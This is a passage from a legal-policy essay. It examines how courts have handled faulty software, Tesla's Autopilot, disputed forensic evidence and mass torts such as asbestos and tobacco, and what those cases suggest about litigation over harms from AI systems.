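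The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules, could probably require prosecutors to disclose more but not abolish the presumption of reliability, because the presumption is part of the common law. At the committee's June 2026 meeting, members agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is also a common law matter. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), contain no item on the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that was also faulty.

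### Tesla's Autopilot

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. The driver is still supposed to pay attention throughout. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

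McGee was obviously careless, and he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who had already settled with McGee, argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and checked more closely that drivers were watching the road. General Motors already sold a system that did both, which helped show that a safer design was practical.

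The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. Before trial, the judge mentioned a 2016 Tesla video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons." Tesla had staged the footage, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In a state that allows the consumer-expectations test, such advertising is strong evidence because it shows what the company encouraged buyers to expect. Plaintiffs have since won verdicts against social media companies with other arguments about software design.

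The dispute over the car's data lasted years. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a file of video and sensor records, then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the file. In 2024 an expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer that proved the upload, and Tesla then found the file on its servers. Tesla told the jury that its earlier denial had been an honest mistake. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead but had not warned McGee to take over. Without an expert able to read a damaged car's memory, the jury would probably never have seen this evidence.

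On August 1, 2025, the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of this. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defense law firm WSHB, describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot. Two California juries had found for Tesla in earlier Autopilot cases.

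The split of fault is reasonable. McGee's mistake was the more immediate cause, but drivers predictably stop paying attention when a car appears to drive itself, and Tesla could have designed for that. The punitive award is easier to challenge. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the driver was mainly responsible and Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensation. That limit, applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, would reduce the $200 million to about $128 million.

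Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the trial, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending after the business group filed a brief in July. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features not standard in the industry. The developer of a new AI system could similarly argue that its rivals had no better safeguards. But courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless, and the General Motors system weakens the Chamber's argument in Tesla's case.

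### Who can afford to look inside, and who has to?

Litigants needed discovery to get Toyota's code and Fujitsu's error logs, and an expert with unusual skills to show that Tesla's file existed. Access to this evidence did not guarantee a correct verdict, as the doubts about Bookout's crash show, but without it the courts could hardly have judged the software. Access also depended on the records surviving, and discovery cannot produce logs that a company never kept.

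Claimants who get access also need money to pay people who understand the material. The subpostmasters needed outside investors to fund their suit. They settled for £57.75 million, and about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish estimates that the Post Office spent more than £100 million defending itself. In the Toyota litigation, lawyers could spread the cost of Barr's work over hundreds of cases. Someone with a single claim for $50,000 would struggle to pay for similar work, even if the claim was strong.

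When nobody can establish whether a machine failed, the legal presumption determines who loses. In the Horizon prosecutions the accused lost, even though the criminal standard of proof is meant to protect them, while under the malfunction doctrine the manufacturer can lose. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, a court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The maker can still rebut the presumption. This is a better starting point than the English presumption because the company that has the code and logs has to explain the software.

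## How have courts judged forensic science?

American courts admitted expert testimony about hairs, bite marks, burned rooms and bullets for decades before anyone properly measured how often the experts were wrong. Yet forensic science is where courts ought to judge experts best, because judges have heard this testimony in many thousands of criminal trials, where prosecutors have to meet the law's highest standard of proof.

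Research outside the courtroom eventually settled the questions about Bendectin and breast implants, because doctors study drugs whether or not anybody sues. But few people outside crime laboratories had a reason to study bullet comparison. Forensic evidence is therefore the hardest test of gatekeeping, because nobody else was likely to produce error rates if judges didn't insist on them.

### Bite marks and burned floors

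In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder, largely because an expert testified that his teeth matched a bite on the victim. DNA cleared him ten years later. Courts had accepted such testimony since the 1970s. In a 2015 study, 39 certified forensic dentists reviewed the evidence from 100 injuries. All 39 agreed in only four cases on whether the evidence was good enough to say if the injury was a human bite.

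Arson investigators used to treat certain burn patterns on a floor as proof that somebody had poured gasoline there. Experiments in the early 1990s showed that an accidental fire can leave the same patterns once a room gets so hot that everything in it ignites at once. Texas nevertheless executed Cameron Todd Willingham in 2004 for a fire that killed his three daughters, and several fire scientists have since found no valid evidence that anyone set the fire. In a 2005 exercise, 3 of 53 investigators correctly picked the quarter of a burned room where the fire had started, while about 13 would have been right by guessing.

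Two groups of scientists reviewed the whole field. One, a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council, concluded in 2009 that nobody had rigorously shown that any method except DNA analysis could consistently link evidence to one person or object. The committee, which a federal appeals judge co-chaired, called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) said that before anyone relies on a forensic method in court, studies must show that it is accurate, that an examiner who repeats the analysis gets the same answer, and that different examiners agree. PCAST found that DNA analysis met this standard for samples from one person or a simple mixture. Fingerprint analysis also met it, although PCAST warned that false matches might be as common as 1 in 306 or 1 in 18, depending on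 the study. Analysis of bite marks, shoe prints and firearms did not meet the standard.

### Hair comparison and the FBI's review

A hair examiner uses a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with a suspect's hairs on 20 or more features. Nobody knew how many other people's hairs would look the same, so an examiner could properly say only that the suspect might be the source. FBI examiners routinely said more than that, and some implied that the hair could only have come from the suspect or gave odds that had no scientific basis.

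In 2012 the FBI began reviewing its old microscopic hair comparison cases with the Justice Department, defense lawyers and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reviewers had found erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trial transcripts (96%) by 2015, and in 450 of 484 (93%) by 2018. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports that 26 of the 28 analysts had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and nine of those had been executed by 2015, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair*.

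The 96% figure is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence. It does not measure how many of the matches were wrong. A 2002 study is a better guide to that error rate. FBI scientists ran DNA tests on hairs that examiners had already compared under a microscope. Of 80 hairs that had looked the same as a known person's, 9 (11%) came from somebody else.

Reviewers found errors in half of the examiners' 1,729 written reports, compared with 93% of the transcripts of their testimony. Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is pressure to win at trial. Testimony is also longer than a report, which gives a witness more chances to say something wrong. Whatever the reason, cross-examination did not stop these witnesses from claiming more than their science supported.

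Cole and colleagues count at least 129 people whom juries or judges falsely convicted partly because of hair evidence, including 15 sentenced to death. State and local examiners handled most of these cases, and in 61% of the cases they handled, they said nothing that the FBI's reviewers would have called erroneous. They typically testified that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's. Cole and colleagues conclude that this cautious testimony was as damaging as the exaggerated kind. Cautious wording clearly did not protect these defendants, but the data cannot quite show that it was equally damaging, because the researchers studied only false convictions and could not see how often such wording led a jury to acquit.

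### A century of firearms evidence

Firearms examiners believe that each gun leaves its own microscopic marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. They fire test shots from a suspect's gun and compare the marks with those on ammunition from the crime scene. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett, Tucker and Scurich, 2024) collects more than 300 court rulings on examiners' testimony, the earliest from the 1870s.

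Many early judges were sceptical. In a California murder case that reached the state's supreme court in 1906, the trial judge struck out an expert's comparison and let the jurors compare the bullets themselves. In 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court called it "preposterous" for a police officer to claim that he knew which revolver had fired a bullet, when hundreds or thousands of others had identical rifling.

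Judges began to accept firearms comparisons in the late 1920s, mainly under the influence of Major Calvin Goddard, who promoted a microscope that shows two bullets side by side. A Kentucky case in which Goddard testified became a standard precedent, although according to Garrett, Tucker and Scurich's shorter history, *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023), the court had admitted his testimony only as a lay opinion. By the 1970s and 1980s courts were routinely admitting testimony from firearms examiners, often citing that case without further discussion. Impressive equipment and confident witnesses had changed judges' minds before anyone had measured how often examiners were wrong.

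*Daubert* should have prompted that question in 1993, but it had little effect on firearms evidence for over a decade. In 2005 Judge Nancy Gertner observed that every court since *Daubert* had admitted the testimony, sometimes without searching review. She admitted it too, barring the examiner only from claiming a match "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world." More than half of the rulings in the database came after the National Research Council's 2009 report. Judges became stricter when scientists outside the field publicly criticized firearms evidence and defense lawyers brought those criticisms to court.

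Most of the stricter judges have let examiners testify but limited what they can say. Some let them claim "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty," a phrase that has no clear meaning and that the Justice Department has barred its own examiners from using since 2020. In 2019 Judge Todd Edelman in Washington, D.C., heard from research scientists as well as examiners and allowed a witness to say only that the gun "cannot be excluded" as the source. In 2023 a Chicago judge put the testimony's value as evidence at a "big zero" and excluded it altogether.

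Edelman's ruling unexpectedly led to the exposure of an error at the city's crime laboratory. In a later case before him, the laboratory had reported that a single gun was used in two killings. Prosecutors, perhaps worried about how he would treat this evidence, asked independent examiners to check it, who concluded that there had been two guns. The laboratory's own examiners looked again and agreed, but after meeting their managers, they reported the result as "inconclusive". Auditors found that the managers had acted to conceal the error, and the laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021.

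After the PCAST report, the federal rules committee considered a separate rule for forensic experts but rejected it, partly because it would have overlapped with Rule 702 and partly because it was hard to say which experts it should cover. The committee settled for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which it described in a note as "especially pertinent" to forensic evidence. This was a missed opportunity, since most judges had already failed to look closely at these methods under a general standard.

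### When is "inconclusive" a mistake?

In 2012 somebody shot Ivan Aguirre-Herrera in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. A police examiner testified, without qualification, that four bullets and a fragment had come from Abruquah's revolver, and a jury convicted him of murder. In June 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland ordered a new trial by 4 votes to 3. Chief Justice Fader's opinion in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (2023) is one of the most careful examinations of error rates by any court.

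Prosecutors relied partly on a study in which examiners matched 10,447 of 10,455 bullets to the correct gun and made no wrong matches. But the examiners knew that every bullet came from one of the guns provided, so they could work by elimination. PCAST compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle. In real cases, examiners may not have the gun that fired the bullet.

Researchers at the Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory ran two more realistic studies. For the second, completed in 2020, they sent 173 examiners sets of bullets and cartridge cases and asked whether each unknown item came from the same gun as the known ones. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, or choose one of three grades of "inconclusive." When the unknown bullet came from a different gun, they chose "inconclusive" 65.3% of the time, so the error rate depends almost entirely on how one counts those answers. The second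 and fourth figures below are calculated from the study's results.

| How "inconclusive" answers count | Error rate for bullets from a different gun |
|---|---|
| As acceptable answers | 0.7% |
| Left out altogether | 2% |
| As false matches, if the examiner saw a near-match | 10.1% |
| As errors, every time | 66% |

Abruquah's expert, the law professor David Faigman, counted every "inconclusive" as an error for matching bullets as well, and got an overall error rate of 53%, which he likened to flipping a coin. That overstates the error rate, because some bullets are too damaged or too plain to classify, and an honest examiner should say so. The official rate of 0.7% understates it, because an examiner could get a perfect score under that method by answering "inconclusive" every time.

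In his dissent, Justice Gould argued that only definite answers matter, since an examiner who says "inconclusive" has not linked anyone to a crime. He has a point. Examiners in the study declared a match for about 77% of bullets from the same gun and 0.7% of bullets from different guns, so a declared match was about 110 times as likely when the bullets came from the same gun. That would be powerful evidence if examiners behaved the same way in real cases.

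The majority doubted that the study results reflect how examiners perform in real cases. Participants knew that they were taking part in a study and that "inconclusive" would not count against them. An examiner working for the police may be more willing to call a near-match a match. James Hamby, a firearms examiner with nearly 50 years' experience who testified for the state, said he knew of no real case in which a second examiner, checking a match, had disagreed with the first. The second examiner normally knows the first one's answer. In the Ames study, where the second examiner did not know it, two examiners put the same bullets in the same category only 68% of the time when the bullets matched and 31% when they did not. Examiners who unknowingly saw the same set twice often put it in a different category the second time.

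Results also varied with the gun and the examiner. Examiners correctly matched 90% of bullet sets from Beretta pistols but only 57% of those from Rugers, and the court had little information about how accurately they could match bullets from Abruquah's Taurus. In the first Ames study, five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. An average error rate can therefore differ greatly from that of the examiner who is testifying.

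The majority was right that the evidence did not support an unqualified match, but its remedy is less convincing. Under Fader's ruling, an examiner may say that the marks on a bullet are consistent with those from a particular gun. The examiners' professional association, AFTE, objected that "consistent with" is vague and could describe a result an examiner would normally call inconclusive. The hair cases support this objection. In a 2020 experiment with mock jurors, most of the milder wordings courts had ordered made little difference to verdicts, although "cannot be excluded" reduced convictions.

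The decision has still affected later cases. According to Maryland Courts, a Maryland appeals court reversed the convictions of a man named Mickens because the trial judge had admitted ballistics testimony no longer allowed under *Abruquah*. Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reports that in August 2025 an appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes.

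### Why are judges stricter in civil cases?

Companies have been much more successful than criminal defendants at keeping out the other side's experts. In 2000 the law professor D. Michael Risinger reported that civil defendants won nearly two-thirds of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts in federal trial courts, while criminal defendants won fewer than a tenth of theirs to the government's experts. A comparison of 57 written opinions on arson experts, a small sample, also found judges stricter in civil cases. This pattern is the reverse of what one would want, since a criminal defendant can lose his freedom or his life.

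One explanation is that judges favor prosecutors. Many used to be prosecutors, many state judges face elections, and excluding a key witness may mean releasing a murderer. Another is that civil and criminal cases involve different evidence. Plaintiffs' experts often offer a new theory about a particular chemical, while prosecution experts use familiar methods that courts have accepted for decades. This difference probably accounts for part of the gap Risinger found. It explains the arson cases less well, because the civil and criminal experts in them came from the same field. Even so, a civil expert who blames one faulty appliance may have a harder task than an investigator who says only that a fire was deliberate.

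The third explanation is that manufacturers and insurers can pay for excellent experts, while most criminal defendants cannot. Anthony Hinton spent nearly thirty years on Alabama's death row after a state examiner testified that six bullets came from a revolver found at his house. Hinton's lawyer mistakenly thought he could spend only $1,000 on an expert, and hired one he knew was inadequate. Even a defendant with money may find nobody to hire. Fader noted that the court had no evidence that any firearms examiner would have been willing and able to work for Abruquah.

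Of the three explanations, money has the best support from the history of firearms evidence. Many judges who had accepted the method for years became stricter once the defense could bring in independent scientists. But money can't explain everything, since the judge at Abruquah's trial admitted the testimony despite what he called a "Herculean effort" by Abruquah's lawyers to discredit the method.

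### DNA software and its source code

The closest precedent for judging an opaque AI system comes from DNA analysis. Standard methods work well on a clean sample from one person, but a gun that several people have touched may carry tiny, overlapping traces of their DNA. For such mixtures, probabilistic genotyping software calculates how much more likely the data would be if the suspect had contributed than if an unrelated person had. The result depends on many assumptions in the program, such as how often bits of DNA go undetected.

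In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men shoot into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Analysts could not interpret the DNA from a revolver found along one man's escape route by ordinary methods, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its TrueAllele program linked the gun to Corey Pickett. When his lawyers asked for the source code, the company offered only to let their expert read it under video surveillance and take notes by hand. The expert could not run the code and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the terms.

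Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and testified for the state, said that reading all 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He considered it irrelevant because more than thirty validation studies and publications supported the program. The trial judge sided with the company.

In February 2021, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that a defendant who shows a specific need for the code must get it, along with records of testing and known bugs, under a confidentiality order. The court said judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, and how to protect the company's secrets. It found that Pickett had met this test.

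The court had good reasons to distrust the validation studies. Perlin or others connected with Cybergenetics had taken part in them. According to Upturn, a technology group that filed a brief, every study predated the software version used in Pickett's case. More fundamentally, a study can show that a method works in general and still miss a programming error that affects only a few cases, as Horizon's bugs did.

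Experience with similar programs also supported disclosure. When a federal judge opened the code of FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, a reviewer found that it did not work as its designers had described. The city stopped using it. An earlier review of New Jersey's breathalyzer software had also found significant errors. The court also cited mistakes in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, but its maker complained in STRmix (2021) that several briefs in the case had described the software incorrectly. Even without STRmix, the other two examples support disclosure because they show that outside reviewers can find errors that a program's owners have missed or kept quiet about.

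*Pickett* is not the general rule. Courts in other states had already accepted TrueAllele without independent review of its code, as New Jersey's attorney general pointed out.

### Which lessons apply to suits over AI?

The treatment of "inconclusive" answers matters for AI cases. If an expert's test for tracing malicious code to a model is wrong only 1% of the time but gives no answer for two-thirds of samples, that error rate may hold only for the easy ones. A judge should ask who ran the tests, whether the right answer was always among the options, and whether the samples resembled the one in dispute. The judge should ask the same questions when a developer's expert cites safety tests to show that a model was harmless.

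Early rulings also deserve unusual care. One Kentucky decision helped get firearms examiners' testimony admitted for half a century, and the first appeals court to approve a method of investigating AI systems could have similar influence. Judges would do better to approve a method for a particular use, based on the evidence available at the time, and to expect later courts to reconsider that approval.

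Confidential disclosure would be easy to use in civil suits over AI, since civil courts have long used protective orders for trade secrets. But the New Jersey court relied heavily on Pickett's right to a fair criminal trial. A plaintiff seeking damages has to rely on ordinary discovery, where the judge can weigh the cost of a request against the value of the claim. Source code would also be less useful to her, because an AI model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read like a program. Her expert would need to run the same version of the model and see how it responds, which is the kind of access that Cybergenetics refused.

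Criminal defendants could seldom afford to challenge bad experts, but an AI developer can, so courts in AI cases are more likely to exclude a plaintiff's sound expert than to admit an unsound one. If courts limit how strongly experts can word their conclusions, a prosecutor can still combine "cannot be excluded" with a motive and a confession. But a plaintiff whose expert can say only that the developer's model cannot be excluded as the cause will lose unless she has other strong evidence, because she must show that the model was more likely than not the cause.

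## How slow are lawsuits, whom do they miss, and do they deter?

A correct verdict protects people only if somebody sues and the case ends before the harm has spread. Lawsuits can also deter harm, but only if companies respond to the threat of a verdict. Asbestos and tobacco are good tests of how quickly courts act, because both products killed huge numbers of people and weak science cannot explain why their victims waited so long.

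### Asbestos

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, for 33 years. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of the day, and that his workmates believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and that October he sued eleven manufacturers. He then developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before the trial. A jury set the damages at $79,436, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in September 1973.

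The Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) lists the medical warnings about asbestos that came before the lawsuit. An English doctor described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, and by the mid-1930s experts universally accepted the hazard. Yet during Borel's career no manufacturer warned insulation workers or tested how its products affected them. In 1945, a study of insulation workers in navy shipyards reported only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done it for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to 25 years or more to appear.

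Litigation took up only about four of the 49 years between the English case and the ruling. The disease was slow to appear, and plaintiffs' lawyers later produced evidence that several large manufacturers had concealed the danger since the 1930s. Regulators were no faster. The Environmental Protection Agency did not ban the last type of asbestos used in the United States until 2024.

After *Borel*, claims grew far beyond what the courts or the companies could manage. The first asbestos bankruptcy came in 1976. Manville, the leading defendant, filed in 1982, and at least 73 companies had filed by mid-2004, according to RAND. Lawyers negotiated two class settlements meant to cover current and future victims, but the Supreme Court rejected them in 1997 and 1999, and the litigation has never had a general settlement.

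*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) estimates that about 730,000 people had made claims by the end of 2002 and that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion. Only 42% of the money reached the claimants, while 31% went to defending the claims and 27% to the claimants' own lawyers and related costs. Delivering each dollar of compensation therefore cost nearly $1.40, compared with 54 cents in the malpractice claims that Studdert studied.

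Claimants received about $41,000 each on average, and much of that money may have gone to the wrong people. By the late 1990s, more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and RAND found some evidence that most of these claimants could still live normally. Many had little choice but to sue early, because the legal deadline could run out before they became seriously ill. Some courts solved this problem by letting people file a claim and leave it inactive until their health got worse. Elsewhere, payments to people without symptoms used up money that future cancer patients would need. Trusts set up by bankrupt companies often pay only a small fraction of a claim's agreed value.

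### Tobacco

Scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and smokers began to sue in 1954. By 1988 they had filed more than 300 suits without collecting any damages, according to EBSCO's *First Monetary Damages Are Awarded to the Estate of a Cigarette Smoker*. That year a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but an appeals court overturned the award. Grady Carter was the first smoker to win a verdict that a cigarette company paid. The US health department's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries* reports that he sued in 1991, won $750,000 in 1996 and received the money in 2001.

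Jurors often blamed smokers for choosing to smoke, and tobacco companies made lawsuits too expensive to pursue. In 1988, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that his side won by making its opponents spend all their money. HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* reports that, because of this strategy, only a tiny percentage of the people harmed by tobacco ever sued on their own.

State governments were much harder to exhaust. In the 1990s they sued tobacco companies to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Lester and Cork explain in *A Complex Achievement* that this shifted attention from smokers' choices to the companies' conduct. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states for at least $206 billion over 25 years, according to Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation*, and agreed to limits on advertising. The companies soon raised cigarette prices by about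 45 cents a pack, which discouraged smoking.

| Stage | Asbestos | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Early medical warning | 1924 | Early 1950s |
| First major success for a victim | 1973 | Verdict in 1996, paid in 2001 |
| General settlement | None | 1998, with 46 states |

The 1998 settlement did not cover individual smokers. In 2000, a Florida jury awarded a large group of them $145 billion in punitive damages. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 and told them to sue separately, though they could rely on some of the jury's findings. About 8,000 sued. HHS reports that juries had decided 105 of these cases by the end of 2013, 71 of them for the smoker. Trying all 8,000 at that rate would take nearly four centuries.

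### How long would an AI case take?

Delays with AI will probably be shorter than these timelines. A hospital knows at once when a worm has disabled its pumps, whereas a disease can take decades to appear. The Toyota and Tesla crashes are better comparisons, and in each case the verdict came about six years after the crash. The malpractice claims in Studdert's study averaged five years from injury to resolution.

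Five or six years is still very slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o 14 months later and GPT-5 15 months after that, with smaller releases in between. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford University's finding that AI models went from 60% to nearly 100% of human performance on a major coding test in a single year. By the time a jury decides whether a developer took reasonable care, the model will probably be several generations old. A ruling about a particular safeguard might be obsolete by then, though a ruling that the developer should have tested its containment would still be useful.

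Delay also weakens deterrence, because a company cares less about money it may have to pay far in the future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 million due in six years is worth about $56 million today. If the payment is 30 years away, as it easily could be with asbestos, it is worth less than $6 million. Some courts add interest to damages, which offsets part of this effect, but the managers who made the decision may have left long before the company pays.

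However, Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company may take more care because litigation is so long and unpleasant. This is plausible for a small developer, but the tobacco companies found that they could benefit from slow and expensive lawsuits.

### Most victims never sue

Court records are a poor guide to how many people have a good claim, because they omit everyone who never filed one. The Harvard Medical Practice Study started from hospital records instead. Doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 hospital stays in New York from 1984 and found 280 patients injured by negligence, of whom eight had made a malpractice claim. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the study estimated that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence made a claim.

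The Harvard Medical Practice Study estimated that there were about 27,000 negligent injuries and 3,600 claims across New York State, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. This ratio overstates how often negligently injured patients sued, because for most of the claims the study traced, reviewers had found no negligent injury in the patient's records. A later study in Utah and Colorado found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue.

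If 1.5% of negligently injured patients make a claim and 73% of those receive money, then q, the chance in Shavell's formula that an injurer has to pay, is about 1%. A hospital that cared only about damages would then take a precaution only if it prevented harm worth roughly 90 times its cost. This overstates the problem, since people with severe injuries are more likely to sue and a few large awards can matter more than many small ones. Eight claims are also too few for a precise estimate. Even so, the chance of paying is so low that lawsuits alone could hardly give hospitals enough reason to be careful.

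Many patients never learn that a mistake caused their injury. Others know but cannot find a lawyer. American injury lawyers usually take about a third of whatever the client wins and get nothing if she loses. If a case against an AI developer takes $300,000 of work and has an even chance of success, the lawyer needs a claim worth at least $1.8 million to break even on average. A family whose child died may have such a claim, but a freelancer who lost $20,000 because an AI agent deleted her files does not.

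The same arithmetic protects a company that does a little harm to many people. An AI system that cost ten million people $20 each would do $200 million of damage, but it would make no sense for any of them to sue alone over $20. A class action can cover everybody in one suit, but judges often refuse to combine claims that differ from person to person, as claims about what a chatbot told each user would. Most class actions against tobacco companies failed, partly for this reason.

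Companies can also use arbitration clauses to block class actions. A customer who accepts one agrees to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, usually alone and with little discovery. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple whose complaint concerned $30.22 in sales tax. The *New York Times* later found that only 505 American consumers had gone to arbitration over $2,500 or less between 2010 and 2014. OpenAI's terms for American consumers include an arbitration clause, which can keep a user's complaint out of court but does not bind a hospital patient who never agreed to it.

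Arbitration is private, and a lawsuit can end up almost as private. A company that settles often requires the victim to keep quiet, and judges can seal the evidence. In 2019 Reuters reported that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of the 115 largest product cases of the previous two decades. The victims' lawyers may also prefer secrecy. In 1996 lawyers suing over Firestone tires noticed that the tires kept failing on Ford Explorers, but they did not tell regulators for four years because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases. By early 2001 regulators had linked about 200 deaths to the tires, most of which happened after the lawyers noticed the pattern.

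### Does the threat of suit make people careful?

Nobody can count the accidents that a law prevented, so researchers compare places where the law changed with places where it did not. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black did this for hospitals in a 2022 article. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could receive for pain and suffering. If liability makes hospitals careful, safety should have fallen in these states compared with states that did not change their laws in this way.

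Zabinski and Black found that preventable complications gradually became more common after the caps, relative to the other states. In an earlier version of the research, they reported this even for complications that rarely lead to lawsuits, such as some infections. That would make sense if hospitals had cut back on safety programs in general. The gradual increase also fits this explanation, but makes it harder to rule out that some other change in the same five states was responsible.

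Other research on medicine is less encouraging, which makes Zabinski and Black's result an exception. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared American soldiers on active duty, who cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who can. They found that immunity from suit reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care, and most of the studies showed no link between the two.

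Doctors may respond weakly because insurers pay nearly all the damages and so few patients sue. Frakes and Anupam Jena suggest that doctors also respond weakly because courts have traditionally judged them by what other doctors do, which protects a doctor who follows a mediocre custom from liability. They found that caps on damages had at most a modest effect on the quality of care, but that doctors seemed to respond more when states changed the standard of care. An AI developer has more money at stake than a doctor and lawyers to advise it, so it would probably respond more strongly. But if courts judged developers by the industry's usual practices, lawsuits would do little to improve those practices.

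Economists disagree about whether product liability is worth its cost. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that it adds much to pressure from customers and regulators. They note that lawsuits against makers of small aircraft rose sharply in the 1970s and 1980s, yet accident rates seem to have continued on their earlier trend. They also estimate that each dollar delivered to a victim requires about a dollar in legal expenses, so the deterrent effect would have to be substantial to justify the system.

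Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that evidence from a few industries cannot support such a broad conclusion, and that markets and regulators have repeatedly failed to stop dangerous products. They also argue that an injured person has a right to hold the responsible company to account, even if doing so deters no one. They are right that the evidence is thin, but they do not have strong evidence of deterrence either. The dispute matters less for AI, because Polinsky and Shavell criticize liability for widely sold products that regulators already watch closely. Regulation of advanced AI is much weaker, so by their reasoning liability should be more valuable there.

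Liability can also change behavior in unintended ways. After a small maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied some of the material, and other suppliers soon faced suits over breast implants. Several large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers rather than take the risk. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change, and estimated that implant patents fell by about 36%. In 1998 Congress gave the suppliers special protection from liability.

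The drop in patents shows that large companies respond to the threat of lawsuits. However, the suppliers responded by leaving the market, and the researchers could not tell how many of the lost inventions would have helped patients. Something similar could happen in AI if a developer went bankrupt and its victims sued the companies that had rented it computers or sold it data, just as asbestos plaintiffs sued companies with smaller roles once the main manufacturers were bankrupt. Carroll and colleagues point out that executives who think lawsuits have little to do with their conduct have no reason to change it.

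The risk to a company's reputation may deter it more than the money it could lose in court. Ramakrishnan quotes *The Conservative Case for Class Actions*, a 2019 book by the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, which refers to several studies that found this. If they are right, secret settlements weaken deterrence even when they compensate the victim fully.

### Does the fear of suit stop companies from looking?

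Ramakrishnan worries that the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating dangers and disclosing them. He accepts that market pressure would have some of this effect anyway, and that a careful company can use its tests to defend itself. But he thinks the incentive to avoid looking for dangers is stronger in AI, because developers face nothing comparable to the regulators who can demand tests or information from makers of cars and chemicals.

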